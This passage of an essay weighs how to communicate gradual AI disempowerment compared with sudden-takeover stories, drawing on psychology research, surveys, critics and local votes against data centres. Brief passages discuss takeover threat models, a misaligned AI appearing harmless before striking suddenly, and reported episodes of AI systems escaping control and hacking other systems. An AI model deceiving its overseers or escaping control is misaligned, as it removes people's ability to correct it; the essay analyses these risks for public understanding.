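Readers of skluug's post explained how the films mislead. The films spend most of their time on gunfights that humans can win, which suggests that the danger lies in robots and that people could fight back. Engineers and officials, who often decide in seconds whether an idea deserves their attention, might also conclude that the speaker got it from a film. skluug accepted much of this, and the discussion came to focus on the audience. Specialists probably need to hear how the concern differs from the film. A government that wanted to spend heavily on the problem would need wide public support, and the emotional impact of a familiar film might do more to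 win it than a careful distinction. One reader who had explained AI risk to others had found that the comparison made the risk feel more real and rarely made it seem less plausible. These were all personal impressions, and another reader urged people to test them.

Trying to avoid comparisons with The Terminator can distort the story. The Vox article that gave readers the wrong idea of Christiano's essay was titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano said that the second half of his essay, which ends with a bang, "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the article's theme caused it to misread the essay or resulted from the misreading.

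A slow story can resemble the film too. In *Terminator 2*, the trouble begins when the American military fits its bombers with computers that fly them perfectly, and then takes human decisions out of strategic defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control that starts in much the same way, with "small, apparently sensible decisions", and continues until governments cannot remove their automated defences without endangering their countries. Audiences may also think of *WALL-E*, in which people live on a spaceship, sitting in reclining chairs while machines do all the work.

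### Plots that are too neat

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks it is silly to dismiss a prediction as science fiction, since talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. In his Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he objects that such predictions simplify events the way films do. In *The Imitation Game*, for example, Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes within minutes. The real work took months of refinement and involved thousands of people.

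Lee sees the same simplification in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that can improve itself might become superintelligent within days or even minutes and take control of the world. In 2024, Lee pointed out that AI was already helping to build its successors without such a sudden jump. Meta had used its Llama models in more than 30 ways to prepare training data for the next version, while the number of people it credited rose from about 170 to 736. He also expected companies to sell many copies of any powerful system, so people would have their own AI to defend them.

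A gradual story avoids both simplifications because it has no turning point and involves many systems. But Lee extends his criticism to slower scenarios by Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, in which people create billions of AI systems that eventually become richer and more powerful than humans. He thinks these scenarios assume that AI systems will have humanlike greed and ambition, whereas the software in a self-driving car has no goals beyond completing the ride.

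This is a bigger problem for Christiano's influence-seeking systems than for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose their bargaining power even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. Lee's examples are also dated. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, still rejects the idea that AI will cause human extinction on its own, but traces the current fear to real episodes in which AI systems escaped control and hacked other systems. Since the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, that part of the story has sounded less like science fiction.

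### Why details make a story convincing

A writer who worries about sounding silly may add detail to show how each event would lead to the next. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported experiments in which adding such detail led people to judge a scenario more likely, when it should not have.

In one study, 245 students in Canada estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The others considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. But the students gave the earthquake and flood an average probability of 3.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a flood from any cause.

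Professional forecasters did the same. At a congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 percent.

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A alone, because it equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, which is at most 1. Yudkowsky applied this to predictions about technology in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist tacks on.

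Gradual stories also depend on a chain of steps. In a typical one, firms hand their decisions to AI, their rivals have to follow, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, governments stop depending on their citizens, and no large country holds out. Each step may sound likely, but even if each has an 80 percent chance, the story has only a 33 percent chance of coming true as told. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws the gradual route with only three boxes, for capable AI, displaced workers and lost autonomy. The outcome is no more likely in this shorter version, because the arrows between the boxes cover the same steps.

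These calculations apply to one route, and there may be others. If a catastrophe could happen in five independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios can also underrate an outcome that could come about in many individually unlikely ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about many paths relies on this reasoning, which only helps if the paths are separate. Bates writes in *Dissolving AI Risk* that most models of AI catastrophe contain several steps that must all come true. Five stories that share a doubtful step would all fail if that step did not come true.

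In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a meek businessman under police investigation, and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by how likely they seemed. Some students' lists said that he had killed an employee, while others' added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Students ranked the version with the motive as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several such problems that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and had not already come to mind.

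Many listeners would probably say that nanotechnology fails the second condition, but an insurer that automates because its rivals have done so meets it easily. If stories about AI work the way the one about Mr P. does, the everyday details that protect a gradual story from jokes will also lead people to overestimate its probability. An honest writer would have to correct for that, perhaps by saying which steps in the story might not happen.

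### What people said when they rejected the warning

The best available data, though old, suggest that ridicule is a smaller part of the problem than the dispute over films assumes. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the statement that García Martínez now shows to lawmakers. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 1,101 Americans said whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one answer could belong to several.

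The most common theme, in 36 percent of these answers, was that other problems matter more, with climate change a frequent example. Another 23.4 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6 percent said it was not a threat yet. Some said people would stay in control of AI (8.8 percent) or pointed to its benefits (8.8 percent), and 5 percent thought it couldn't do such harm. Only 2.9 percent, about ten people, mentioned science fiction, and two people said AI couldn't hurt anyone without a physical body.

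Some of the mockery falls outside the science fiction theme. One person whose answer was mainly about human control spoke of "catastrophic fairy tales", and another called the risk really far-fetched. Even so, most of these people had more urgent worries or didn't believe the claim, and weren't mocking it.

A gradual story might have helped persuade the two people who thought AI needed a body, since an AI doesn't need one to approve loans or draft laws. It might also have persuaded the person who thought governments using AI on their own people were a greater danger than rogue AI. It would have done little by itself to persuade those who put climate change first, and a process that takes decades could reinforce the view that AI is not a threat yet. People who rejected the idea of extinction might have wanted an explanation of how it would happen, or they might have rejected any story with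 that ending.

The survey can't show which, because none of its participants read a story of either kind. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also made it easy for people to answer that those were worse. The participants came from an online panel and didn't represent the whole population. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the reasons people give for an opinion may not be the ones that produced it. Ridicule could also do damage in other ways, for example by discouraging an official who privately accepts the risk from saying so in public.

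### Mockery of the slow story itself

There is no direct evidence that people mock gradual stories less than sudden ones. Getting it would require showing comparable audiences one story or the other and recording how many people found it ridiculous.

Some indirect signs favour the gradual story. *Slopworld 2035* is by a writer who is "generally dismissive" of stories about AI doom, but it tells one in which humanity loses its power to AI that is stupider than people, through hype, greed and overconfidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes a participant who thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when the real danger is slow, accumulating damage to society. These are only two people, but they show that someone can scoff at a takeover and still take a slow decline seriously.

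CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026, presented gradual disempowerment without mockery and quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggests that the story also attracts few jokes because few people know it. Columnists need a reference their readers will recognize, such as *The Terminator*, which came out more than 40 years ago.

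Other warnings about slow disasters haven't escaped ridicule. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming alongside nuclear war and AI as popular predictions that industrial technology was about to destroy civilisation. Most of those disasters were supposed to build up over decades. A gradual story about AI fits easily into such a list, especially if the predicted date keeps moving.

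Critics can also attack whoever is telling the story. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* accuses both Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, who became known for criticising social media, of making a career out of AI panic. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the idea that its products could destroy humanity. Critics can make these accusations whether the predicted destruction is sudden or gradual.

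Other familiar accusations fit the gradual story less well, at least so far. Clear examples of critics calling it Luddite are hard to find, although the label would be easy to apply to a story in which machines replace workers and everything goes wrong. Accusations of moral panic, meaning exaggerated public alarm about a new threat, have mostly been aimed at takeover stories. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debate about whether a future AI will wipe out humanity pushes aside questions about who owns the data, who holds power and who profits. Those questions are prominent in the gradual story. Its scholarly critics have mostly disputed it rather than mocked it. *Why do we need social singularity?*, for example, objects that such scenarios leave out how societies absorb technology.

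The most common dismissal may be that the problem is just capitalism. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Capitalism limits the focus on AI’s long-term impact on people* wrote in 2023 that it "has nothing to do with the technology itself" and lies with the people who finance and deploy it. This opinion is serious rather than mocking, but it leaves AI out of the explanation. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, accepts the label but still considers AI dangerous. He argues that AI which works exactly as intended could gradually corrode democracy, perhaps irreversibly, just by amplifying the concentration of wealth.

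Steinberg's column is a small example of how the slow story might fare as a joke. Gemini told him that an AI could manipulate people, take over factories and supply chains, and leave humans unable to turn it off. He wrote "We're kinda there now" rather than calling this absurd.

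## Would people notice and stop it? Serious objections to the slow story

Someone who doesn't find a gradual failure story ridiculous can still think it would never happen. If control passes to AI over many years, people have many years to notice, organise and take it back. Anyone telling a gradual story has to explain why people would not use that time. A sudden takeover story avoids this objection because its victims discover the danger too late.

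### Societies that do not fight back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences made a detailed version of this objection in August 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* finds that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which the effects of AI strengthen their causes and make things worse. A company that replaces its workers with AI, for example, may grow richer, lobby for looser rules and replace more workers. But the same layoffs could anger voters, who might then elect a government that restricts the company. This is negative feedback, and a scenario that leaves it out can hardly end well.

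Jedlička thinks this gap comes from treating technology as the force that drives history and society as passive. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends on what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. Customers who think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it. A backlash could therefore begin well before AI has taken much power from anyone.

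Jedlička has historical examples of backlashes against new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, protesters have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and a resistance movement of people it has displaced, and he thinks this could turn violent.

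He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can keep tight control of how companies use it. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument for permanence depends on almost every powerful country following that path.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of extremely powerful AI changes how it develops, possibly before it exists. Predicting a catastrophe could then help prevent it.

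The critique makes a stronger case that people would resist than that they would win. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps so far, but only a civilisation that escaped them all can look back on its record. He doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

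### When people sleepwalk into disaster

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and forecasters made similar mistakes about resource shortages and the millennium bug. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that forecasters often slide between predicting what will happen and warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

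Schubert claims only that this bias is a reason to be somewhat less worried. One reader replied with examples of disasters that people failed to avert, such as the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and the 2008 financial crisis. Another pointed out that nobody could measure the bias without a representative sample of past predictions, which would be hard to assemble.

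Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and the list is more useful than the examples. One condition is that the disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react, which doesn't apply to a slow decline. The gradual story meets the others rather well. The danger may be hard to observe, as when official figures improve while the things they measure get worse. Voters may care more about immediate problems. Each firm or country may gain by leaving others to hold back. The problem may also be harder than people first thought, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. On these criteria it looks more like climate change than like the millennium bug, which had a known date and a known remedy.

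Institutions also tend to respond to shocks more than to forecasts. The essay *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Before the launch, Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances but remained complacent. By 1959, the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. A decline made up only of small steps might never produce a comparable shock.

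How much time people would have to respond depends on what "gradual" means. Suppose the imaginary firms that delegate their decisions to AI grow 10 percent a year relative to their rivals, and that people become alarmed when these firms hold a quarter of the market but can no longer reverse the change once the firms hold three quarters. The ratio of the firms' output to everyone else's would have to rise ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, which would take ln 9 / ln 1.1, or about 23 years. With a 20 percent advantage it would take about 12 years, and with a 50 percent advantage a little over five, or roughly one parliamentary term. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, warns that gradual disempowerment is slow only compared with a sudden takeover. He cites Benjamin Todd's summary, which suggests it could happen over five to ten years.

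### Whether those who resist must lose

Kulveit and colleagues themselves ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." They argue that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture feed into one another, and that anyone who resists will eventually lose their place to someone who doesn't. They add that firms have more reason to evade a limit on AI the more it costs them.

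This argument is mainly that people would fail to stop the process, even if they noticed it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to notice it earlier, such as tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

The claim that resisters lose is plausible for a single firm in an open market, but a law can bind every firm at once. If every insurer must have a person decide disputed claims, none loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying. The argument then holds only if AI companies block or evade the law, or foreign competition makes it too costly to keep. Both could happen, but the paper does not show that the companies' influence would grow faster than the opposition to them. Its example of the tobacco industry also counts against the argument, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most of the advertising.

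So the reply is nearly circular for the early stages, but it is stronger for the later ones. The Luddites and everyone else in Jedlička's history lived in societies that needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI removes that need, past resistance becomes a poor guide to future resistance.

The two sides are closer than they look, because Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene and Jedlička accepts that people could lose control permanently. They disagree about whether people will resist hard enough while institutions still need them. In the story about insurers and ministries, voters fight back only after nobody knows how to do the work without AI. Anyone telling this story would have to explain why voters waited so long.

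The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, argued that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society conspired against them, but that this hardly ever happens. He thought AI systems in China and the United States were similarly unlikely to join forces against people, and expected "checks and balances forever".

Mowshowitz answers that gradual disempowerment involves no conspiracy. Owners let their AI systems act on their own because checking every decision would put them behind competitors who don't. The systems might then keep one another in check without protecting people, much as rivalry between humans does little to protect monkeys. This answers Cowen's point about conspiracy, but it again assumes that competitors cannot agree on a limit. Mowshowitz thinks such an agreement would take coordination on an unprecedented scale.

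### What the votes against data centres show

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. They favoured limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

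Much of this opposition came from ordinary residents. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. These places may not be typical, since the issue had already reached the ballot there, but Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. This opposition is hard to reconcile with a story in which society gives way without a struggle.

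They may still have acted too late in some places. The city of Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning laws in 2025 to allow data centres. In November 2026 about 80 percent of voters backed a ban on data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, whose project there would draw 250 megawatts, sued the city nine days after the election. It argues that the ban cannot apply to a project that already has permits and is substantially built (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

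The votes are only partly relevant to the process that gradual stories describe. Residents were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and someone can vote against a data centre for those reasons without objecting to an insurer using software to settle claims. That software can also run on computers elsewhere. If a town rejects a data centre, the project and its tax revenue may go to a town that wants it.

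Only wider rules could prevent that, and states have been more cautious than towns. In June, *As data center worries grow* (Collins, 2026) found that state bills to restrict data centres were struggling to pass. By August, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York's example.

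Local resistance could still slow the handover of decisions to AI, whatever motivates it. If enough places refuse data centres, computing will become scarcer and more expensive, and replacing people will save firms less money. The movement has kept growing since the election. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause on data centres until the end of June 2027.

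The votes are good evidence that people can organise against AI while they still have political power, but much weaker evidence that they would take back decisions they had already delegated. A better test would be whether voters or customers insist on human decision-makers when an AI system is cheaper, works well and causes no local nuisance.

### The same slow pace, the opposite conclusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, but they think people will stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. An invention has little effect on the economy until companies turn it into products and other organisations learn to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central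 power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

Dangerous uses spread more slowly still. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and cautious organisations to keep slowing such uses, and expect new rules to follow failures. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as automatic pauses in trading.

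The essay supports this with figures on how little people used AI at work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are too old to show how fast AI is spreading now.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, decades of small handovers to AI end with people powerless. Narayanan and Kapoor think those decades would instead give institutions time to correct their mistakes, while more and more human work would consist of controlling AI. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They argue that drastic limits on AI would make things much worse if it turns out to be a normal technology.

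A strong objection to the gradual story is that firms may not hand decisions to AI as soon as it becomes cheaper, because unreliable systems make expensive mistakes. This is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

But the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly respond to visible failures. Doctors will complain about a sepsis tool that overwhelms them with false alarms, but nobody has an obvious reason to complain about an AI system that settles claims quickly and accurately. A gradual story can consist largely of systems like the claims system. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, so they leave open the possibility that people lose control later. A storyteller who stresses how slowly AI takes over accepts their premise and has to give the audience a reason to reject their conclusion.

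### If something faster happens first

People who expect a sudden takeover object instead that the gradual story gives humanity too much time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence with unintended aims would move against people once it could win. A slow decline could run its full course only if AI became capable enough to replace almost everyone, yet for years no system was both able and inclined to seize power. Anyone who thinks developers cannot align such systems will find this unlikely. A misaligned AI might also do better to appear harmless and then strike suddenly, because taking over ministries one by one could alarm the public.

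Mowshowitz takes both dangers seriously and places one after the other. In his Phase 1, humanity must align AI and prevent its catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, Phase 2 begins, and people must keep control of the future even though AI is better than they are at essentially everything. Gradual disempowerment is his baseline for Phase 2, "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". He calls this the good scenario because humanity would have survived long enough to face it. He also thinks it would be harder to prevent than the development of dangerous AI, since governments would have to stop firms and individuals everywhere from using systems that already existed and worked.

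A gradual loss of control can be the default outcome in this sense and still be less likely than a sudden takeover. Suppose the chance of a sudden takeover is 60 percent, and the chance of a gradual loss of control if no takeover happens is 50 percent. The overall chance of the gradual outcome is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, a third of the chance of a takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 10 percent instead, the same calculation would give 45 percent for the gradual outcome. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree completely about how a slow decline would work and still disagree about which danger is greater.

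### Choosing a story because people will accept it

A campaigner who privately expects a sudden takeover may be tempted to tell the gradual story because it sounds less like science fiction. Whether this is honest depends on what the campaigner believes and how the audience will understand the story.

There is a reasonable case for telling the gradual story even when the campaigner worries more about another danger. No warning can cover everything, and Mowshowitz complains that people tend to demand a single argument or scenario. A doctor worried mainly about lung cancer may talk to a smoker about breathlessness because the smoker will listen to that. If the campaigner thinks a gradual loss of control is a real danger and describes it accurately, nothing in the story is false.

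Campaigners who mainly fear that an AI will seize power could mislead people by telling the slow story instead, because people usually assume a warning describes what the speaker fears most. People may also support the wrong remedy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, among other measures. Those policies might protect people's influence over institutions, but they would do little to stop a company from building an AI that seizes power. People who supported them could think they had dealt with the danger when the one that worried the campaigners remained. If a journalist later discovered what the campaigners really expected, the public would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

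Even a carefully worded message can mislead people about what its supporters believe. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. That week he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He thought the statement described a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, one to take seriously without panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

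Campaigners may also be tempted to exaggerate how likely a disaster is. Schubert notes that a warning about what will happen if nobody acts can seem weak, because people know that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, and may prevent the disaster by prompting a response. But a speaker who doesn't believe the prediction is deceiving the audience, even if the prediction helps prevent the disaster. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions instead. A campaigner could say how likely people are to lose control if governments leave the matter to competition, and how likely if governments limit what firms may delegate. This would also meet part of Jedlička's objection, because it acknowledges that resistance could change the outcome.

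A campaigner who sincerely fears two outcomes can reasonably choose which to describe first based on how the audience is likely to react. If they think the second is more likely, they should say so, and they should ask for policies that the story they lead with supports. Someone who thinks a gradual loss of control has almost no chance of happening should not use it as a warning, however well audiences receive it.

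## Does a story without a villain or a date convey urgency?

People can believe a warning, and even find it frightening, without acting on it. Campaigners often respond by looking for a more vivid story, but "vivid" covers three different effects. A story may be easy to picture. It may make a danger feel close, so that it seems it could happen soon and to people the listener knows. Or it may prompt the listener to act, for instance by writing to a politician or changing their vote.

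How vivid a message is and how urgent it feels can vary independently. A film about an asteroid strike is easy to picture, but few people leave the cinema worried about asteroids. A letter announcing a rent increase offers very little to picture, yet it may send a tenant to a council meeting the same week.

The gradual failure story does poorly on all three. Its decisive change is a loss of bargaining power, which nobody can photograph. Its early steps are familiar, since most people have dealt with an insurer, but the catastrophe is far off. Persuaded listeners also have no obvious way to act, because no single company is responsible and there is no deadline.

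### Which threats alarm people

In a 2006 Los Angeles Times essay about why global warming worried people so little, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that the human brain responds most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and abrupt. He pointed out that Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed hundreds of thousands of people a year worldwide, because anthrax was an attacker's weapon. He also noted that Los Angeles drivers had merely grumbled as traffic grew much worse over decades, and he thought they would have revolted if it had happened in a day.

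A sudden takeover story can have all four features, as when an AI system deceives its makers and kills people within months. The story about insurers and ministries has none of them by default. Nobody in it intends the outcome, most of the decisions are legal and reasonable, and each year looks much like the one before.

Gilbert's essay proposes an explanation but doesn't test it, and there are exceptions. Damage to the ozone layer was slow, invisible and unintended, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that caused it. They had advantages that people worried about a gradual loss of control don't have, including a short list of chemicals to ban and manufacturers who could develop substitutes.

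Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, treated the same difficulty as a problem of storytelling. In his 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, he used "slow violence" for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning from toxic waste, and that people often don't recognise as violence. News organisations and governments pay attention to explosions, but a chemical that causes cancer 20 years later gives them no comparable event, and its victims are often poor people whom few others listen to. Nixon studied writers, many of them also activists, who had made such harm visible.

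The comparison with AI is limited because slow violence has victims from early on whom a writer can visit. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be healthy and richer than ever while they lose their say over the future, and a reporter who interviewed them could find that most were satisfied.

A slow danger can still be urgent, because the time to act may run out long before the harm arrives. Suppose that in 15 years people will lose the ability to reverse the handover to AI, and that preventing this would take 12 years of training staff, passing laws and negotiating treaties. Governments then have three years to begin. But to see the urgency, a listener has to do the subtraction and trust both numbers.

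### Do vivid messages persuade?

Much advice to campaigners assumes that more vivid messages persuade better. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*).

Blondé and Girandola then combined the results of 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that had randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. They measured the difference with d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. For attitudes, d was 0.31, which means that the average person who saw a vivid version held a more favourable attitude than about 62 percent of those who saw a plain one, compared with 50 percent if there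 were no effect. For stated intentions, d was 0.39. When the researchers removed studies with extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

Vividness probably helps modestly, and it may help less in warnings about AI. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the messages advertised products or gave health advice. The effect on attitudes was also smaller when the topic was unpleasant. Blondé and Girandola counted pictures, concrete wording and personal testimony as forms of vividness, and testimony had a larger effect on people's intentions than the others. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone's claim, that person can testify about it, but nobody can testify about a permanent loss of control that hasn't happened.

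Vivid detail can also backfire. In 1984 *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reported experiments supporting the idea that the effect of vividness depends on the favourability of the information that comes to mind. This is a problem for gradual failure stories, which usually begin with cheap goods, quick service and falling crime. A writer who describes these benefits vividly may make readers look forward to them.

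Campaigners could also overestimate the effect because they judge a message by how persuasive it seems. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive but did not change their own attitudes. A focus group may likewise call a story powerful without being persuaded by it.

Research on frightening messages has found effects of a similar size. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that appeals to fear changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of d = 0.29. Some of the comparison groups had seen no message at all, so this overstates what a writer would gain by making an existing message more frightening. The appeals worked better when they told people how to avoid the danger and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Getting vaccinated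 is much closer to that kind of request than a long effort to keep people involved in running institutions.

Telling a story seems to add even less to a message. Also in 2015, Fuyuan Shen and colleagues combined studies of health messages and found that stories persuaded slightly better than other formats, with a correlation of about 0.06, or a d of roughly 0.13. The advantage varied so much between studies that a new experiment could easily find the version without a story more persuasive. Some people may still need a story to understand how AI could go wrong, but these results give little reason to expect the story format itself to make them act.

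### Letters from 2050

Climate change is the closest parallel to a gradual loss of control, because it also builds up through many ordinary decisions and the worst harm comes long after them. Climate communicators have spent years trying to reduce what psychologists call psychological distance, the sense that something is remote in time or space, will happen to other people, or may not happen at all.

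Research on climate change gives inconsistent results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which people who felt that climate change was closer to them were generally more engaged with it, though some studies found no link or the reverse. It also cites researchers who argue that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it.

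Their own trial tested an unusually personal message on American parents with a child aged 15 or under. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read a factual report. Another group read the same content as letters an AI had written in the voice of someone living in 2050. For a third group, the AI wrote as each parent's own child, grown up, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

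The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 but not support for a package of climate policies. Empathy was 0.63 points higher than in the control group among people who read a stranger's letters, and 0.54 points higher among those who read letters from their own child. Support for the policies, measured on a seven-point scale, was 0.01 points lower than in the control group for the stranger's letters and 0.05 points lower for the child's, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

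Participants could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Donations were 3 percentage points higher among readers of the stranger's letters and 4 points higher among readers of the child's, but neither difference was statistically significant. A small increase is still possible, since the margin of error for the child's letters ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10.

The result may have been disappointing because the letters made the good future seem less likely. Readers of the stranger's letters rated its likelihood 0.42 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did, and readers of the child's letters rated it 0.30 points lower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so this explanation is tentative. People who thought the good future more likely also tended to support the policies more, so a story that makes success seem out of reach could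 lose some of the support it gains through sympathy. The risk is particularly relevant to gradual failure stories that explain at length why every attempt to resist would fail.

All these figures come from people who had read about both futures. The researchers had planned this restriction, which left 1,654 of the 2,422 people who passed the initial checks. The groups were uneven, with 659 people in the control group, 515 who read a stranger's letters and 480 who read their child's. People who finish reading an emotional letter may differ from those who finish a report, so the groups were less comparable than random assignment would have made them.

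### When people help write the story

Powdthavee and colleagues also mention a 63-country study in which writing a letter to future generations was among the more effective ways to increase support for climate policy. Participants in their own study only read letters. Writing may work better than reading because people have to imagine how the danger would affect lives they know. An experiment from October 2026 tested something similar.

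Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own lives after some event. The AI writes the opening and suggests short continuations, which the participant can accept or ignore. In one preregistered experiment, with 1,007 participants, the topic was cuts to science funding, and people imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of them. In another, with 894 participants, the topic was a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared people who used the system to write about the topic with people who read an expert's story on it and people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

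The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the topic scored, in standard deviations.

| Measure and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

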